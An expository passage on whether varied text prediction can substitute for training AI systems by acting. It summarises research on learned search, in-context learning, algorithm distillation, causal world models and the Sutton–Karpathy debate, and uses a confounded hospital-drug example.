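Most reinforcement learning in these studies scores a finished answer. Chu and colleagues had a program check each attempt at the card game, return a comment and let the model try again with all its earlier attempts in view. With the same computing budget, training with up to ten attempts raised success under the new card values by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 2.99 for five attempts, 2.15 for three and 0.48 for one.

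The cards stay the same whatever the model answers, so the model practises correcting an answer but never deals with a situation that its own mistake has changed. In Sokoban, by contrast, a bad push changes the puzzle. Yue and colleagues suspect that the lack of such interaction is one reason the trained models they tested stayed within the limits of their base models. They couldn't test this because all their tasks ended with a single answer.

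## Can a great variety of text replace a variety of tasks to act in?

Developers have to build every environment in which a model acts, while text about almost every human activity already exists. If variety leads a network to work out its answers instead of storing them, a large corpus might replace many environments. That would require prediction diversity (the variety of text or records a model learns to predict) to have the same effect as control diversity (the variety of situations in which a system acts and learns from the results).

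### Stored answers and learned search

Training can prepare a network for many situations by tuning a response to each one, or by teaching it a procedure that finds a response when needed. Hubinger and colleagues compare these options with a toy model, measuring the work in bits. Each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration, so ten bits leave about one policy in a thousand.

Suppose training can supply P bits altogether, and there are N situations that each need a completely different policy. Teaching the network a search that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of the P bits. The rest has to cover all N situations, so the number of bits available in each one is

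$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the toy model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest. For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with that search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, search hardly matters. With 1,000, training should spend its whole budget on it.

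The result depends on no two situations sharing a policy. But a rule such as "don't push a box into a corner" covers thousands of Sokoban levels, so the effective N may be much smaller than the number of situations. The toy model also assumes that a search is about equally hard to learn however many situations it handles. Hubinger and colleagues call several of their assumptions questionable and offer the formula only as a sketch.

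They also give an argument that doesn't depend on variety. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general procedure for finding a path, so training that favours short descriptions might produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. Limits on running time, such as a language model's fixed number of layers per token, have the opposite effect because they favour rules worked out in advance.

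Training also has to be able to find a search procedure through small improvements. Half of a search procedure may work no better than none, and then gradual training may never find the whole. The path-star task seems to be an example, because left-to-right networks needed easier versions of the problem to learn it even though the training graphs were enormously varied.

### Variety in a prediction task

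The formula doesn't require a reward for acting, so N could count passages of text, as long as the model has to work something out in each one. A new maze followed by its solution qualifies, but "The capital of Texas is" doesn't, because the best way to predict the next word is to remember it. A corpus can therefore cover many topics and still have a small N.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how task variety affects a transformer trained only to predict. Each task is a set of eight hidden weights. The transformer reads up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise, and predicts each sum from the examples before it. They trained networks on from a few to a great many tasks, keeping the total at 128 million sequences, and then tested them on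 weights not used in training.

The study compared each network with two ideal predictors. A memorizer assumes that the hidden weights are one of the sets used in training and averages those sets according to how well each fits the examples. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the weights directly from the examples. Suppose there were only one weight, which was always 1 or 3 in training. On a new task with a weight of 5, the memorizer would answer as though the weight were 3, while regression would soon get close to 5.

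With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorizer, so it did well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward regression and eventually matched it closely. Adding more sequences from the same tasks made the network more like the memorizer until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more sequences made it more like regression, and so better at tasks it had never seen.

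The networks that learned the general method didn't fully minimize their training loss. The memorizer would have scored better on the training tasks because it uses the fact that their number is finite. Generality here depended on an imperfect fit, as exploration did in the route-finding model of Wang and colleagues. Larger networks, which can memorize more, needed a greater variety of tasks before they switched to the general method. A stronger penalty on large parameters reduced the variety needed.

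This is good evidence that diverse prediction tasks alone can favour learning a general procedure over storing answers. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the network never chose which numbers to see next and regression requires no look-ahead. The network might also compute its answer without comparing alternatives, in which case it wouldn't count as a learned optimizer.

### What text reveals about its writers

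Unlike random regression problems, text is written by people with a purpose, which a model can infer to help it predict the text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can infer and represent properties of a passage's probable writer, including beliefs and goals, and that these representations influence what the model writes next. For example, a letter that describes a broken zip and mentions the date of purchase will probably end by asking for a refund, and a model that represents the writer's goal can predict this before the word "refund" appears. Andreas surveys evidence that even the unreliable models of 2022 represented writers in this way to some extent, but claims only that they model communication in a narrow sense.

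Hubinger and colleagues connect this to learned optimization. Predicting a person who is weighing options may require a process similar to weighing them, and a network that has learned such a process could use it for other purposes. They note that this could apply whenever people produced the training data, even if the task isn't explicitly about people. They report no experiment on this conjecture.

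Prediction can also be harder than writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that the difficulty of predicting internet text isn't capped at the ability of the smartest person who wrote any of it. His example is a list in which each entry has the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. To write the entry "8633, 89, 97", a person picks two primes and multiplies them. To predict it, a model has to factor 8,633 before it reads the 89. With large enough primes, prediction becomes practically impossible even though the entry is still easy to write.

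The example shows that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human ability. It doesn't show how far training will get, since a model can lower its loss in many ways that are easier than learning to factor. Some critics accepted that prediction has no such ceiling but rejected Yudkowsky's further claim that prediction is a harder task than being a human, because being a human has no fixed level of difficulty either.

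Even a perfect model of what writers know and want would leave some questions open, because text about actions depends on which actions people took and why.

### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose that doctors at a hospital give a drug only to severely ill patients. Severe patients recover 40 per cent of the time with the drug and would recover 20 per cent without it. Mild patients recover 90 per cent of the time either way. The drug is useful, but the records list only who received it and who recovered, and omit the confounder, severity. They show a recovery rate of 40 per cent with the drug and 90 per cent without, so a model that predicts the records perfectly predicts a lower chance of recovery for patients who take the drug.

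Records from a thousand more hospitals with the same rule would make the two rates more precise but no less misleading. Recording the severity of each case would show that every treated patient was severely ill, but there would still be no record of a severe patient who went without the drug. If 60 per cent of severe patients would have recovered untreated, the drug would be harmful, and the records would be the same.

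Now suppose one hospital assigns the drug by tossing a coin, and half of its patients are severely ill. Of the patients who get the drug, 65 per cent recover, compared with 55 per cent of the others. With 400 patients in each group, a conventional statistical test would detect a difference of this size about four times in five. Researchers can therefore learn from a single trial of 800 patients whether the drug helps, which they could not learn from millions of ordinary records.

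A predictor can learn from a trial without running it if a journal publishes the results and the corpus includes that journal. A shortage that leaves some severely ill patients untreated could be nearly as informative, if it affects patients regardless of how ill they are.

Variety of topics can't replace variety in how people chose their actions. A corpus on medicine, sailing and cooking would teach little about the effects of actions if every expert in it acted on knowledge that the text leaves out. Closed-loop training almost automatically provides the needed variety in how actions are chosen, because the model's own choices can't depend on facts it has no access to.

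### Records of trial and error

Training records can be useful even if they come from a learner that hasn't yet mastered its task. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, had an ordinary reinforcement-learning program learn many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict the actions in these histories, showing it several attempts at a task at once. Finally, they kept its weights fixed and had it play tasks it hadn't trained on.

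One task takes place in a dark room of nine by nine squares. The player knows its own position but not the goal's. Each attempt lasts 20 steps, and the player gets a reward of 1 for each step it is on the goal square. A recorded learner wanders at first, finds the goal, and goes there more directly in later attempts. To predict the learner's actions well, the transformer has to infer from earlier rewards how the learner will improve. When the transformer itself plays, those predictions become a policy that improves from one attempt to the next.

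The transformer did this in every environment tested. In a version with an invisible key and an invisible door, fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions appeared in training, but it still played nearly perfectly on a test made up mostly of new combinations. In a three-dimensional maze, it came within 13 per cent of a system that had trained by acting for a billion steps. In a game with ten slot machines, the better payouts were on odd-numbered machines 95 per cent of the time in training and on even-numbered machines 95 per cent of the time in the test. The transformer still did almost as well as the program whose records it had learned from.

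Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer on expert play alone, and it failed to explore or improve in most of the environments. An expert that knows where the goal is goes straight there, so its records don't show how to look for the goal or what to do after failing to find it. As with the hospital that treats only severe patients, the choices depend on knowledge missing from the records. When the researchers gave both transformers a half-trained player's play to start from, the one trained on expert play stayed at about that player's level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

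The transformer was trained open-loop, but on histories from 2,000 to 4,000 runs of closed-loop learning on closely related tasks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a predictor can acquire a method of learning by trial and error, but weak evidence that web text teaches one, because people seldom publish a complete, ordered record of their failed attempts. The transformer also needed two to four attempts in its context to learn a nearly optimal method, and for a task that takes days, the record of even one attempt can be very long.

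### Learning to experiment by watching

A textbook describes selected experiments, not the full history of failures. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether a system could learn to be a scientist from such material and then carry out new experiments itself.

Their simplest test has five variables, A to E, that influence each other in a pattern that changes every time. The player first has five steps to set variables and observe what happens to the others, and then must make one named variable as large as possible. A program that plays optimally supplied the recordings. It changed each variable in turn, worked out the pattern, and chose the best intervention. A transformer-based agent learned to copy its actions by behaviour cloning.

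In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal player's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value. In another version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the agent learned to test exactly those five, even for combinations new to it.

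Copying worked here because the recorded player's experiments didn't depend on anything hidden from the learner. The player tried every relevant variable regardless of the pattern, much as the coin toss doesn't depend on severity. The sequence of experiments was therefore easy to copy, and the results contained everything needed for the next decision. The agent still had to run its own experiments during the test, because observing the variables without changing them wasn't enough.

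Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations in ordinary language helped an agent learn an experimental strategy from recordings in a more complex setting, where it works from images and has to find the object that differs from the rest. Explanations even made it possible to learn from training data in which two possible causes always occurred together. If the right object is always both the only red one and the only round one, the agent can't tell from the recordings alone which property matters, but it can learn this from the sentence "it is the only round one". The researchers also report that a 70-billion-parameter language model, trained only to predict the next word, could extend a strategy of experimentation to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples with explanations and reasoning.

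Text can include explanations that silent recordings of behaviour lack, but these can't replace every missing experiment. A reader who saw a note that the hospital treats only severe patients would have reason not to trust the comparison between 40 and 90 per cent, but still wouldn't have the missing figure of 20 per cent.

### What any competent agent must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind generalize this limit. Both concern world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls this term loosely defined, since people use it for anything from learned simulators to models that generate observations and actions together.

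Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when somebody changes its environment and tells it what has changed. They prove that if it can do this for a large enough set of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment, whatever its training. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge which patients are at risk without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

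The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. It varies a random mixture of changes to the environment until the agent switches from one decision to another. An optimal agent switches where the two decisions are equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong, and for small shortfalls from optimal performance the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

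The theorem constrains predictors and actors equally. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn the causal model, and so can't adapt in this way, if its training data don't determine that model. The hospital's records would be the same whether 20 or 60 per cent of untreated severe patients recovered, but the right decision about the drug would be the opposite. No learning method can be reliably right in both cases unless it also reads something that bears on that recovery rate.

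The theorem assumes a lot about the agent, which must cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment. It also covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as a diagnosis, which excludes driving a car or planning a route. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper that, according to its title, extends the theorem to decisions that do alter the environment.

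*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue long sequences of goals in an environment with a finite number of states. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Othello-GPT's representation of the board isn't a world model in this sense.

Their method infers these probabilities from the agent's choices, without asking the agent for them. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The agent can meet its goal either by pressing a left-hand button and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a right-hand button and then having it open more than k times. A perfect agent presses the right-hand button for every k up to 29 and the left-hand button from 30 onward. The switch at 30 shows that the door opens about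 30 per cent of the time.

Real agents make mistakes. If an agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals with up to n parts, the theorem bounds the error in each recovered probability:

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. With n = 10,001, it is within 0.007. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays fixed for long enough goals.

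An agent needs a world model only when its goals extend over several steps. When goals concern only the state right after the first action, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all of them whatever the transition probabilities are. Those probabilities therefore can't be inferred from its choices.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the whole state of the environment. It also shows that the agent only needs to handle a much narrower range of goals. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random, though doing so makes the recovered estimates less accurate.

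Richens and colleagues stress that although the agent's policy contains a world model of this kind, the agent doesn't necessarily use it to plan. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer training by action. In their own test, with 20 states and five actions, they trained the agent on recordings of random behaviour. With longer recordings, it could pursue longer goals and the probabilities recovered from it became more accurate, even though it always failed completely at some goals. Open-loop training was enough because the recorded actions were random, like the decisions of a hospital that tosses a coin.

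Learning to pursue new goals in one environment also requires less knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. If a barometer always falls as a storm arrives, a traveller who knows this can plan well for any destination without knowing whether the barometer causes the storm or the reverse. The traveller needs to know which causes which only if somebody pushes the needle down by hand. A variety of goals therefore doesn't replace a variety of interventions, and neither does a variety of topics.

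### The dispute over learning from experience

In 2025, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in an essay that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. They wrote that the knowledge available in human data was approaching its limit in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitation can't discover what people don't yet know. They cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program.

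Sutton went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said its predictions don't affect the world or serve a goal, so it gets no feedback on whether an action was right.

Patel objected that imitation can give a system a good starting point for learning by experience. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly replied that animals don't learn everything from their own experience. A newborn zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already provided much of that ability. Karpathy suggested that pretraining plays a similar role for language models, though by a very different and cruder process.

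Every run that Chu and colleagues started without supervised training failed, which supports these replies on the value of a starting point. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but few tasks outside games and formal proofs offer such quick, safe and reliable feedback. A trial of a new drug takes months, and a bad choice can hurt a patient.

Sutton's claim that language models don't learn what will happen is too strong. A model that reads the first half of a report on a drug trial and predicts the results is predicting what happened to the patients, and training on the actual results corrects it if it is wrong. His argument is stronger where nobody has run the experiment, or where the person who did never wrote it down. A model that can act can choose an experiment to fill such gaps, which a model that only reads can't do. But the model that can act must first identify what information it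 lacks, and a reward for correct final answers doesn't directly teach it to do this.

A later defence of language models, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that calling a language model a next-token predictor confuses different levels of description. The post claims that at the level where that description fits, a person is also a predictor, whose brain predicts what they will sense next. But it isn't useful to describe someone doing algebra as merely predicting sensations, and it could be just as unhelpful to describe a model doing algebra as merely predicting tokens.

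This is a fair reply to the claim that a system trained to predict can only predict. But reading still isn't equivalent to acting, because a child who drops a spoon from a high chair can drop it again from the other side, while a model that reads about falling spoons gets only the drops that somebody chose to describe.
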